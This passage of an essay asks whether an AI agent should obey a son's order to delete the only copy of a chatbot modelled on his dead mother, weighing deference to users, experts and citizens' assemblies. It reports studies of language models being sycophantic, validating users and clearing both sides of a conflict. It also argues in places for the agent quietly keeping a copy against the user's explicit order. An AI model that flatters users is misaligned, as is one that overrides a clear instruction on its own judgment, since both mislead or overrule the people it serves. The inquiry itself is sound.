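He knows circumstances that the agent might not find in his files. His mother may have hated being recorded, his sister may already have her own copy, or he may have given the order at two in the morning after a bad dream. Asking him is the easiest way to find out, but that only requires consulting him, not deferring to him. Once he has mentioned the sister's copy, the agent can weigh that fact as it would if she had mentioned it herself. What he knows also doesn't answer the unsettled question of how much the chatbot's request should count.

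A person's authority over their own life is a different kind of reason to defer, because it doesn't depend on their being right. In the example from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Dr Betty lets her patient Allan choose his anesthetic, although she thinks his *r* from the earlier model is very low on this question. If she were going by who was more likely to be correct, she would choose it herself. She defers because the drug would go into his body and he would be the one to have the bad night.

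The case for deferring to Allan depends on the details of the example. He is alert, so he can understand what Betty is offering. He bears nearly all the consequences himself, and he can presumably change his mind the following night. If he were delirious, Betty would need to find someone to decide for him. If he tried to refuse the drug on behalf of the man in the next bed, she could ignore his refusal.

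The son's order is partly like Allan's refusal and partly like a refusal on behalf of the man in the next bed. Whether he goes on living with the chatbot is up to him, and he can stop talking to it and paying for it without explaining himself to the agent. But whether anyone can ever run it again also concerns his sister, and perhaps the chatbot. The agent could defer to him on the first question and treat the second as open, for example by offering to move the only copy to his sister's computer. He might fairly object that the chatbot contains private messages his mother sent to him alone, so the line between his affairs and his sister's is partly unsettled too.

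The son can also be held accountable for the choice. His sister can ask him why he did it, tell him he was wrong and refuse to visit until he apologises. Doing the same to a file manager would achieve little. But accountability only protects those who can complain, and a deleted chatbot can't. Holding the son accountable also makes sense only if the choice was really his. If the agent's wording produced his "yes", he takes the blame for a decision he barely made, while the developer has a record that the customer confirmed it.

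*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company providing an AI is a third party to every relationship a user has with it, and influences that relationship. It also argues that the right behavior for an AI depends on its role. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness seems broken if its job is to screen people for mental illness, but reasonable if it is a maths tutor. By this standard, a file manager should mostly do as it is told and not bring up grief. But this file is also the only likeness of its kind of the siblings' mother, so an order about the file is also an order about the likeness.

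### One user and a million users

The sister has said what she wants, but the agent isn't asking her to decide anything. If it obeys the son, it relies on one answer from one person, who might well have answered differently on another day, as many participants in the kidney studies did on the hard pairs.

The same question will come up in other households. Suppose a million users ask copies of this agent to delete such a chatbot, each copy asks its user to confirm, and 60% say yes. The agents then erase 600,000 chatbots. Nobody decided that most talking likenesses of the dead should go, yet the result is the same as if somebody had, and people who grow up with it may come to regard it as normal. (Letting each car owner choose whom the car should spare in a crash would have a similar effect.)

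If the question has one correct answer that holds in every household, separate deference also wastes information, because each agent ignores what the other 999,999 users think. With an *r* of 0.6, about 400,000 of the million users are wrong. If their errors were independent and every agent followed the majority, all the agents would almost certainly be right.

But the majority is a good guide only if people are right more often than not. If most of them are misled by the same thing, such as a familiar voice, and *r* is 0.4, a majority vote would get the answer wrong in every home, while deferring to each user separately would get it right in 400,000 of them. Nobody knows whether *r* is above or below 0.5 here, so deferring separately at least hedges against getting the answer wrong everywhere.

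### How readily AI systems agree with their users

An AI's opinion could help the son if it were independent of his. But language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with, flatter or validate the user. If the son discusses his decision with one, it may just repeat his own view.

This is hard to measure on moral questions, because no answer key shows when agreement is unwarranted. One approach is to compare models with people. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. The models accepted the user's description of the situation in 90% of their replies, compared with 60% for the people. A son who calls the chatbot a program would therefore probably get advice that treats it as one. The models also offered emotional reassurance far more often (76% against 22%), but that is less worrying,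 because a bereaved man may need some warmth. *FIGS* (2026) criticises this style of test for counting warmth as sycophancy.

A more telling test is to describe the same conflict to a model from each side separately. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) did this with four models, using 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and counted how often a model cleared both parties. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82.3% of the conflicts through the interface that programmers use, compared with 43.0% in DeepSeek's public chat service. ChatGPT-5.3 showed the opposite pattern, clearing both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in the public service.

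Some of these double acquittals may be sincere, because the models could only answer that the writer was or wasn't at fault, and a model that blamed neither side had to clear both. But the researchers chose conflicts in which the forum's users had blamed one party. An agent that sides with whoever is asking could tell the son he is right to delete the chatbot and then tell his sister she is right to want it kept. Each sibling would go into their next argument believing that a neutral party had backed them.

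An AI's reply also depends on how it understands its task. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on dilemmas from the same forum. When they told the models to give a verdict and then explain it, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they pasted in the story with no instructions, that fell to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict at all. Most of the rest was sympathy and practical advice. A son who just tells his agent what is going on will probably get the kind of reply the models gave without instructions.

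However, the models didn't simply take the narrator's side. They blamed the narrator slightly more often when van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The models seem to have treated the claim of innocence as grounds for suspicion.

Models also change their answers when someone tells them what other people think. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favored a particular answer. On moral questions, the models abandoned answers that matched the benchmark 37.1% of the time and corrected ones that didn't 36.8% of the time. On factual questions, they abandoned matching answers less often (31.8%) and corrected the others more often (40.2%). Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad. But the moral questions had two options, and the models initially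 got only 50.3% of them right, which is no better than guessing. A model that was guessing would be expected to follow good and bad hints equally. The result may be more relevant to unsettled questions than to ethics in general, since nobody has a well-founded answer to unsettled questions.

### What agreement does to the user

Sycophancy would do little harm if people discounted it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot to endorse what some participants had done, about as often as commercial models do, and to disapprove of what the others had done.

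Those who heard approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In messages to the other person, 50% of those who had heard approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had heard disapproval. Whether the researchers said a reply came from an AI or a human made no difference to these judgments.

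The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers explain that they left one out because participants often took neutral replies as approval. An agent that says little to stay out of the matter may therefore be taken to approve.

They also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, here the son's sister, or to consider that person's point of view. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", even though the chatbots had only repeated what the participants already thought.

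A son who makes this mistake becomes too sure of himself. Suppose he is 60% confident that deletion is right, and believes that the agent gives correct advice 80% of the time. The agent agrees with him. By Bayes' rule his confidence should rise to

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86.

But if the agent would have agreed with anything he said, he has learned nothing and his confidence should still be 0.6. If half of its replies are automatic agreement and half are real advice, it should be about 0.69.

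The agent then asks for his decision, and the son, who was wavering an hour ago, firmly says "delete." If the agent defers, it acts on his first reaction, which is no more reliable than it was before the conversation. His hesitation, which was the best sign that he hadn't made up his mind, is also gone. Here the agent echoes the son's leaning, whereas the sons in the previous section echoed the agent's. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the logs show a user and an AI in agreement.

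Participants in the experiments also rated the approving chatbots' replies as better, trusted those chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little reason to fix the problem, and that training on users' ratings has probably made it worse. Ratings may not be the main cause, though. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of their training. On the test of social sycophancy, the models scored 41% to 53% before learning to follow instructions, and 75% to 84% after training on example conversations. Later training on preferred answers changed the scores by at most about four points. Large commercial models may differ, but if they follow the same pattern, a developer that ignored users' ratings would still have a sycophantic agent.

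### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have begun to write down how their models should handle such situations. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI issued several versions of its Model Spec during 2025. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to favor their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only them. OpenAI asks its models to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. Under either rule, Betty should leave the choice to Allan.

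Both companies also tell their models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI adds that a model shouldn't change its stance merely to agree with the user. Klem and Peters's results for ChatGPT-5.3 suggest that OpenAI's instructions have not been enough to prevent sycophancy.

OpenAI wants its models to fairly describe the significant views on contested moral and political questions. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to give balanced information and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This is sensible advice for a conversation, but an agent with a delete command must either run it or not, so it can't act in a balanced way.

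Anthropic says more about moral uncertainty in general. It doesn't commit Claude to an ethical theory, and asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigor and humility it would bring to open factual ones. In practice, it wants Claude to have a strong default toward conventional behavior and norms that most people share. This default is a good safeguard against clever arguments for terrible acts. It helps less with the chatbot, because the agent doesn't know which conventional norm applies.

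The companies differ more over people outside the conversation. Anthropic asks Claude to use its own judgment in weighing possible harms to them, considering how severe and reversible a harm is and whether those affected have consented. OpenAI forbids its models to help with various kinds of harm, but otherwise keeps them closer to their instructions. A model may consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but must not act directly on that aim unless someone tells it to. An OpenAI agent would therefore have little basis for defying a clear order and keeping the chatbot for the sister's sake. Claude would have somewhat more, although Anthropic too prefers it to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic steps of its own.

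Both companies rank instructions from the businesses that build products on their models and from the people who use those products. The sister is neither, so the ranking doesn't cover her. Both companies also want agents to take special care before doing something that can't be undone, which usually means checking with the user, who in this case is the son.

Anthropic partly addresses the problem of a million users by asking Claude to imagine everyone who might send a given message and to choose its response as a policy for all of them. This treats the million answers as a single choice. But Claude makes that choice, and an agent that follows such a policy is no longer deferring to each user.

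### Is anyone else entitled to decide?

A defender of deferring to the user could accept all the evidence on sycophancy and reply that it is a reason to fix the AI, not to overrule the son. People disagree deeply about what the living owe the dead. One family finds a talking likeness obscene, and another can't imagine a funeral without one. A developer that wrote a single rule for both would be imposing a view on one of them, justified only by its control of the software. Until a community works out a norm, somebody has to decide, and the people living with the chatbot have more at stake than the company.

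Leaving the choice to users also keeps mistakes small and varied. If some families keep their chatbots and others don't, people can compare how each choice turns out, which they couldn't do if an agent applied one answer everywhere. A norm may grow out of that experience, much as norms about photographs of the dead presumably did.

This is a good argument for letting households differ, but it doesn't settle who decides within a household. The agent obeys the son because the account is in his name. If his sister had built the same chatbot from the same messages, her agent would keep it, however much he objected. The outcome depends on who signed up for the service, even though the family, the facts and the disagreement are the same. Nobody has a better claim than the son, but that doesn't entitle him to decide about something his sister stands to lose.

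The argument is weaker still if the chatbot might be able to suffer. People once defended a father's power over his children, and an owner's over his animals, by saying that outsiders had no business interfering in another man's household. The children and animals who suffered as a result had no say in it either. The chatbot may be nothing like a child or an animal, but the son can't settle that question by appealing to his authority over his own life.

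These objections count mainly against erasing the only copy. The agent can still take the chatbot off his computer, end the charges and never bring it up again. It can store a copy, as suggested earlier, tell him it is doing so, and suggest that he talk to his sister. He may resent this from software he pays for, and it does put a little of the agent's judgment in place of his own. But he can still find the file and delete it himself, so the agent has delayed him without taking the decision away.

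## Deferring to experts

If the agent stores a copy of the chatbot, it has time to ask someone better informed than the son. It could write to a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, a bereavement counsellor, and a moral philosopher. They all know things the siblings don't, but it isn't obvious that any of them knows whether to delete the chatbot.

### Facts, arguments and verdicts

The neuroscientist and the counsellor are experts in facts. The neuroscientist can explain what theories of consciousness imply about such a program, and the counsellor can describe how people grieve. Facts like these can settle a moral question if people already agree on what follows from them. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* gives examples from hospitals, where ethicists agree that a patient who is capable of deciding may refuse any treatment. They are often unsure whether a particular patient is capable,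 but once a doctor establishes that the patient is, they can conclude that the patient may refuse.

In the chatbot case, people don't agree on what follows from the facts, and they also don't know the most important fact, which is whether the chatbot can suffer. No accepted test can show this, so the neuroscientist could know exactly how the chatbot works and still be unable to tell.

The professor is an expert in moral argument. Suppose the son says that the chatbot's request doesn't count because it is only text. She can point out that a paralysed woman who types her requests also produces only text, so he must mean something else, perhaps that nobody is behind the words. This is a better objection, but she can't tell him whether it is true.

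In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) calls someone a weak moral expert if they know several moral positions that might be correct and can reliably work out what each implies. A strong moral expert also knows which position is correct, and so reaches true verdicts. Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers can help the public as weak experts, by showing people what each theory would commit them to and letting them choose.

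An agent can consult a weak expert on any question, including an unsettled one. But her skill gives it no reason to adopt her verdict, because she can vouch only for conditional conclusions. To defer on what to do, the agent needs a strong expert. No one can be a strong expert on an indeterminate question, since no verdict is correct until someone decides. Someone could be a strong expert on a question whose answer exists but is unknown, though philosophers disagree about whether such experts exist and whether anyone should take their word.

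### Taking moral beliefs on trust

In "Moral Experts" (1972), Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers can be expected to reach well-founded moral conclusions more often than other people, because philosophers understand moral concepts, are trained to spot bad inferences, and have time to gather information and think. Mintz-Woo replies that time helps someone become an expert but isn't part of being one. For example, a good cook works faster than a beginner. The other two advantages are skills in argument, which lead to correct verdicts if people usually go wrong by reasoning badly from good premises. In the chatbot case, though, people don't know which premises to start from.

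Most philosophers seem to agree with Singer that moral expertise exists. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believed in it and thought philosophical training helps people acquire it. They disagreed about what it consists of, and they are not neutral about the value of their own training.

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath drew attention to how strange it seems to defer on morality. People readily take a chemist's word about chemistry, but someone who thinks eating meat is wrong only because an expert told him so seems to have missed something. This is a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, some people presumably know those answers better than others,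 and it is hard to see why the rest shouldn't defer to them.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the explanation that deferring on morality is suspicious in the same way as deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. This explanation fits the chatbot case fairly well, because nobody has had much practice with the question.

Alison Hills has a different worry. Her 2009 article "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" describes a woman who hears from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong and simply believes it. The woman's belief may be true, but she doesn't understand why it is true. Hills thinks people should aim for that understanding, and that acting rightly without it deserves less credit. If the son deleted the chatbot on the professor's word, he couldn't explain his decision to his sister or work out what to do about a chatbot of his father.

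David Enoch replies in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014). He imagines a man who supports each war his country starts and later concludes that he was wrong, while a friend is right from the beginning. Enoch thinks the man should defer to his friend when the next war comes. If the man insists on judging for himself, he exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged for the sake of his own moral achievement. Enoch grants that something valuable is missing when people defer, but he doesn't think preserving it justifies that risk.

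His argument seems stronger for an AI agent than for a person. Few people care whether a file manager deserves moral credit, but the siblings, and perhaps the chatbot, would be harmed by its mistakes. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, also thinks moral risk is the best way to frame how an AI should decide when the people affected disagree. The AI could apply a moral theory regardless of their views, look for a fair compromise between them, or treat their views as evidence about the truth. An agent looking for evidence would give the professor's opinion extra weight if she were more likely to be right, but one looking for a compromise would have no reason to count it, because she isn't a party to the dispute.

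### How to recognise a moral expert

Enoch's example works because the man eventually reaches a firm view of each war and can check his friend's record against it. A weather forecaster's record is even easier to check. But nobody has reached a firm view on an unsettled question yet. The agent could check the professor's past verdicts on chatbots only if it already knew the correct ones, in which case it wouldn't need her.

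An agent could choose experts by their moral theory. The philosopher Cholbi argues that a moral expert must hold the correct theory, so if utilitarianism is true, only utilitarians qualify. But the agent would then have to settle which theory is correct, one of the oldest disputes in ethics, before it knew whom to ask.

It could also look at questions that were once open and now have an accepted answer. Jeremy Bentham wrote in about 1785 that sex between men should not be a crime, which speaks well for his judgment. Aristotle, who was at least as good a philosopher, defended slavery. This kind of test assumes that present opinion is correct, and it favours thinkers who made mistakes that people still make. It might still show which habits of thought have tended to lead to mistakes, such as ignoring anyone who can't complain.

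Another proposal is to judge advisers by whether people's lives go better after following their advice. That could identify a good adviser on marriage or careers, but the son's relief or regret wouldn't show whether the professor was right about the chatbot.

Moral philosophers disagree widely, so they don't offer the reassurance that independent agreement among experts would. Suppose 100 ethicists split 60 to 40 over a question that has one correct answer. Either 60 or 40 of them are right, so one chosen at random has a reliability *r* of at most 0.6. With the payoffs assumed earlier, obeying someone was better than storing a copy only if *r* was above 0.8. The majority might be more reliable than a single ethicist, but only if ethicists tend to be right on such questions, which is what the agent was trying to find out.

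### Do philosophers give steadier answers?

Even if nobody knows the correct answer, researchers can test whether experts change their judgment when only the presentation changes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) did this with professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Participants judged related cases, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him one's own, and the researchers varied which case came first. The order shifted all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

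The order in which philosophers read trolley problems also affected the principles they endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read the problems in one order, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read them in the other order.

In a second experiment in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers a better chance to use their expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question about it. These participants took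 roughly twice as long as the rest.

Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. The other was to push someone into its path or, in another version, drop him through a trapdoor. Among participants who read the pushing version, 24% rated the two actions as equally good or bad when diverting came first, but 45% did when it came second. Order affected philosophers about as much as other participants. Even among the 99 professors specialising in ethics whose answers fitted this analysis, the share who rated their two cases equally rose from 26% when diverting came first to 56% when it came second.

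Participants also chose between a safe and a risky rescue programme, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. When the outcomes were described as people being saved, 32% of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 79% when they were described as people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Neither being made to reflect nor being familiar with such problems reduced the effects of order and framing, and the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these specific problems.

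The 47-point gap means that at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently under the other wording. If the question had a correct answer, a random philosopher given a random wording would choose it at most about 77% of the time. But there may be no correct answer. Both programmes save the same number of people on average, so a philosopher could find either choice acceptable and be swayed by the wording.

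*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021) later found some signs of an advantage for experts. The experiment tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing influenced both groups overall, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. When the effects were analyzed separately, only the disease-type problem significantly affected the philosophers. Laypeople also answered differently depending on whether a question mentioned five swimmers being saved from a shark or a fisherman being killed. The swimmer result would not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, though one of the two researchers said he would bet on a successful replication. The experiment found nothing like the gap between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics.

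Defenders of philosophers' intuitions had relied on comparisons of that kind. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes their argument that people don't doubt physicists or mathematicians just because the public gets those subjects wrong, so they shouldn't doubt philosophers just because the public's moral intuitions are unreliable. The experiments make this argument hard to maintain for quick verdicts on cases.

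A more modest reply is that philosophers are experts in distinctions and arguments, which a questionnaire barely tests. A published argument can take months to write, and other philosophers then try to find fault with it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, to change her view of it depending on the order in which she saw the cases. Their 2012 result on double effect counts somewhat against this reply because it concerned a general principle, but the result didn't reappear in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 62% after the other.

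*Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) objects to separating understanding from judgment in this way. If philosophers understand moral problems better, they should also judge them better, other things being equal. This is plausible when people go wrong because they have missed a distinction, but less so for the chatbot, because the professor could understand every argument and still not know whether the chatbot is someone the son could wrong. The agent would probably learn more by asking her what follows if the chatbot's request counts, and what follows if it doesn't, than by asking whether to delete the chatbot.

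### The Harvard committee and brain death

Governments and universities have often asked experts to answer questions raised by new technology. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Until then, breathing, heartbeat and brain function had always failed within minutes of each other, so nobody had needed to decide which one marked death. The first human heart transplant, in December 1967, made the question urgent.

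A committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, published its answer in August 1968. Most of its 13 members were doctors, but it also included a lawyer, a historian and a theologian. The committee proposed that doctors could declare a patient dead if he was completely unresponsive, made no movements, had no reflexes and couldn't breathe without the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm this. Doctors would have to rule out drugs and extreme cold as causes, then repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

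The committee relied on medical knowledge for the claim that such patients would not recover, and that claim has held up well. A 2010 review for the American Academy of Neurology found no published case of an adult recovering brain function after doctors made the diagnosis using the Academy's criteria. The 24-hour interval was more of a convention, and American guidelines later stopped requiring it in every case.

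No test showed that a patient in this condition was already dead, as opposed to dying or permanently unconscious. The committee chose to count such patients as dead and gave practical reasons: keeping them on ventilators burdened their families and hospitals, and an outdated definition of death could cause controversy over transplants. These are reasons for wanting an answer, but they don't show that this answer is true.

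The choice has lasted in law. Under a model statute of 1981, which most American states adopted in some form, a person is dead when all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly ceased. A presidential commission supported this standard by arguing that the brain holds the body together as a single organism. In 1998, however, the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases of bodies surviving for at least a week after brain death, one of them for more than 14 years. Some of these bodies healed wounds and fought infections. A later presidential council kept the same practice but justified it differently.

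Some families have never accepted brain death as death. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds, and she remained on a ventilator until 2018. An attempt to rewrite the model statute defining death stalled in 2023 because those involved couldn't agree.

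### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

The British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born. Its members included doctors, scientists, lawyers and a theologian. They considered, among other things, whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on human embryos, and for how long. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing licensed research for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to keep an embryo alive for research any longer.

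Biologists had discovered that around day 15 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, along which the body begins to form. Until about then, an embryo can still split into twins, which some people took as a reason to think it wasn't yet an individual. But development is continuous, and the committee acknowledged that biology alone didn't determine which stage should be the limit. It chose a definite number of days because the law needed a clear line and the public needed reassurance. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and a larger group objected to creating embryos specifically for research.

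Parliament put the 14-day limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. It survived for decades partly because it didn't stop scientists from doing anything they could otherwise do, since nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for nearly that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos going for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. The main international society for stem cell research dropped its absolute ban on going further in 2021, and in 2024 the British regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days. Scientists can also grow embryo-like structures from stem cells. These never go through fertilisation, so the rule doesn't specify when to start counting.

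The limit is easier to revise than the definition of death because its authors presented it as a decision. Parliament could move it to 28 days without claiming that anyone got a fact wrong in 1984. The Harvard committee's successors, however, had to explain why the patients really were dead, and Shewmon's cases cast doubt on their explanation. Still, openly choosing a limit doesn't persuade everyone. People who believe that an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation had no more reason to accept day 14 than day 28.

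An expert committee could set a similar rule for chatbots of the dead, for example that nobody may erase the only copy until 90 days after a relative objects. If a legislature adopted it, the agent would have a definite rule to follow. The agent wouldn't need to believe that the committee's members were strong moral experts, any more than an embryologist has to believe that something morally decisive happens on day 14. But it would be following the rule because it was law, and expertise alone doesn't make a recommendation law. The 14-day limit, for example, was only advice from 1984 until it became law in 1990.

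### Comparing AI models with ethicists

The agent might skip the human expert and ask another AI system, especially if it had evidence that the system gave moral advice as good as the expert's. "AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise" (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this kind. Americans rated advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

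As the title indicates, this measures perceived expertise. A reader who doesn't know the right answer can judge whether advice is clear, kind and well argued, but not whether it is correct. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also thought highly of chatbots that merely agreed with them. Advice columns mostly deal with families, friends and colleagues, which readers can judge from experience, but a high rating for advice about the chatbot would mainly show that the advice was persuasive.

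Experts can judge the reasoning more closely. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write scoring guides for 1,000 dilemmas. The guides contain 23,018 criteria, such as whether an answer identifies a relevant consideration, explains a trade-off or avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed each guide. An AI judge checked models' reasoning against the criteria. Models scored between 72.0% and 85.5% on avoiding harmful advice, but the best model scored 65.1% on integrating conflicting considerations.

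Some of the dilemmas are fairly new, such as whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. But the rubrics don't specify which choice is right. Chiu and colleagues tested this by having experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving the choice open is sensible for dilemmas with more than one defensible answer, and it lets a model score highly whether it argues for deletion or keeping.

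The scores may also reflect how the experts wrote their criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write rubrics instead of answering the dilemmas. On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics from three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the human rubrics' content, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68.2% to 71.9%. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics were less general than the benchmark's own instructions required. Rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

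They conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. This seems right about spotting considerations. But even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2% of the human content, close to the leading models, so the test may mostly reward long lists of things that could matter. Deciding how much each one matters is harder, and on an unsettled question the experts who wrote the rubrics don't agree on that either.

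Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid relying on experts by testing whether a model's decisions are consistent. They put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks, including responding to a chemical leak while under orders to wait for legal review. Paraphrasing the situation changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three. A developer could run a similar test on the chatbot case without knowing the right answer. The test would expose a model whose verdict depends on the wording, but a model that always deleted disputed chatbots and one that always kept them could both pass.

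## Deferring to citizens' assemblies and other deliberative bodies

A government or an AI company could also put an unsettled question to a deliberative body, a group of ordinary people, often chosen by lot, who are given time to hear evidence and discuss it before issuing a joint judgment. Citizens' juries usually have a couple of dozen members, while citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position*. Ireland has convened such bodies on same-sex marriage and abortion.

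A government would not convene a citizens' assembly over one family's chatbot, but it could ask 101 people to write a rule for every case in which a user orders an agent to delete the only copy of a dead relative's chatbot and another relative objects. The agent would then defer to the assembly by following its rule, whatever the family members in a particular case say.

### The procedure, step by step

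Organisers start by drawing members at random, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. A lottery avoids leaving the decision to the son just because the account is in his name. It also brings in people who have never lost a parent and people who find the idea of such a chatbot distasteful.

Members then receive a briefing meant to teach them the relevant facts. Someone who answers alone may not know that a language model can write a plea without feeling anything, or that storing a copy of one costs almost nothing.

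Assembly members then hear witnesses who disagree. The son tends to see the matter the way it is first described to him, but an assembly could hear one witness call the chatbot property and another compare it to human remains, and question them both.

Next, members talk in small groups with facilitators, who try to stop confident speakers from taking over. A person who answers alone may never have to give a reason, so they can mistake a feeling of relief for a judgment. In a group, somebody will probably ask for a reason.

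An assembly's members draft their recommendations together. The agent's question allowed the son only a yes or a no, but an assembly can write "wait 90 days, unless the relative agrees to take the copy" and add its reasons. The reasons help an agent handle a case that the rule doesn't quite fit.

Finally, the members vote, which shows how much they still disagree. If they also vote partway through, the organisers can see whether opinions are still changing. A single answer from one person doesn't show whether that person would say the same next week.

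### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting a group's vote in 1785. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each member has the same reliability *r*, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With three members and an *r* of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for any one member.

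For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *r*ᵏ × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. As *n* grows, this approaches 1 if *r* is above 0.5 and 0 if *r* is below it.

| How members judge | One member | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
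| Independently, *r* = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Independently, *r* = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| *r* = 0.6, but half the time all follow one briefing | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the briefing is right half the times that everyone follows it, so an assembly of 101 members is right about 74% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98 ≈ 0.74). Recruiting more people could raise that to at most 75%, but a briefing that was right 90% of the time would raise it to about 94%.

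The shared briefing alone is enough to take the assembly below 80%, the level at which obeying someone became better than storing a copy.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, say that real voters almost never satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Versions with weaker assumptions exist, but anyone who relies on one has to show that its assumptions hold in the case at hand. That is especially hard for an unsettled question, because nobody has had the feedback that would show whether *r* is above 0.5. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, a majority of 101 is right with probability (0.98 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, even though the vote would often look decisive.

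It is also doubtful that members' judgments are independent. People without a norm to compare a briefing with have little to go on except the briefing itself, films about talking machines and whatever analogy another member mentions first. Enríquez and colleagues also note that people tend to treat related sources as if they were independent. A member might grow more confident after hearing the same point from five others, even though all five got it from the same witness.

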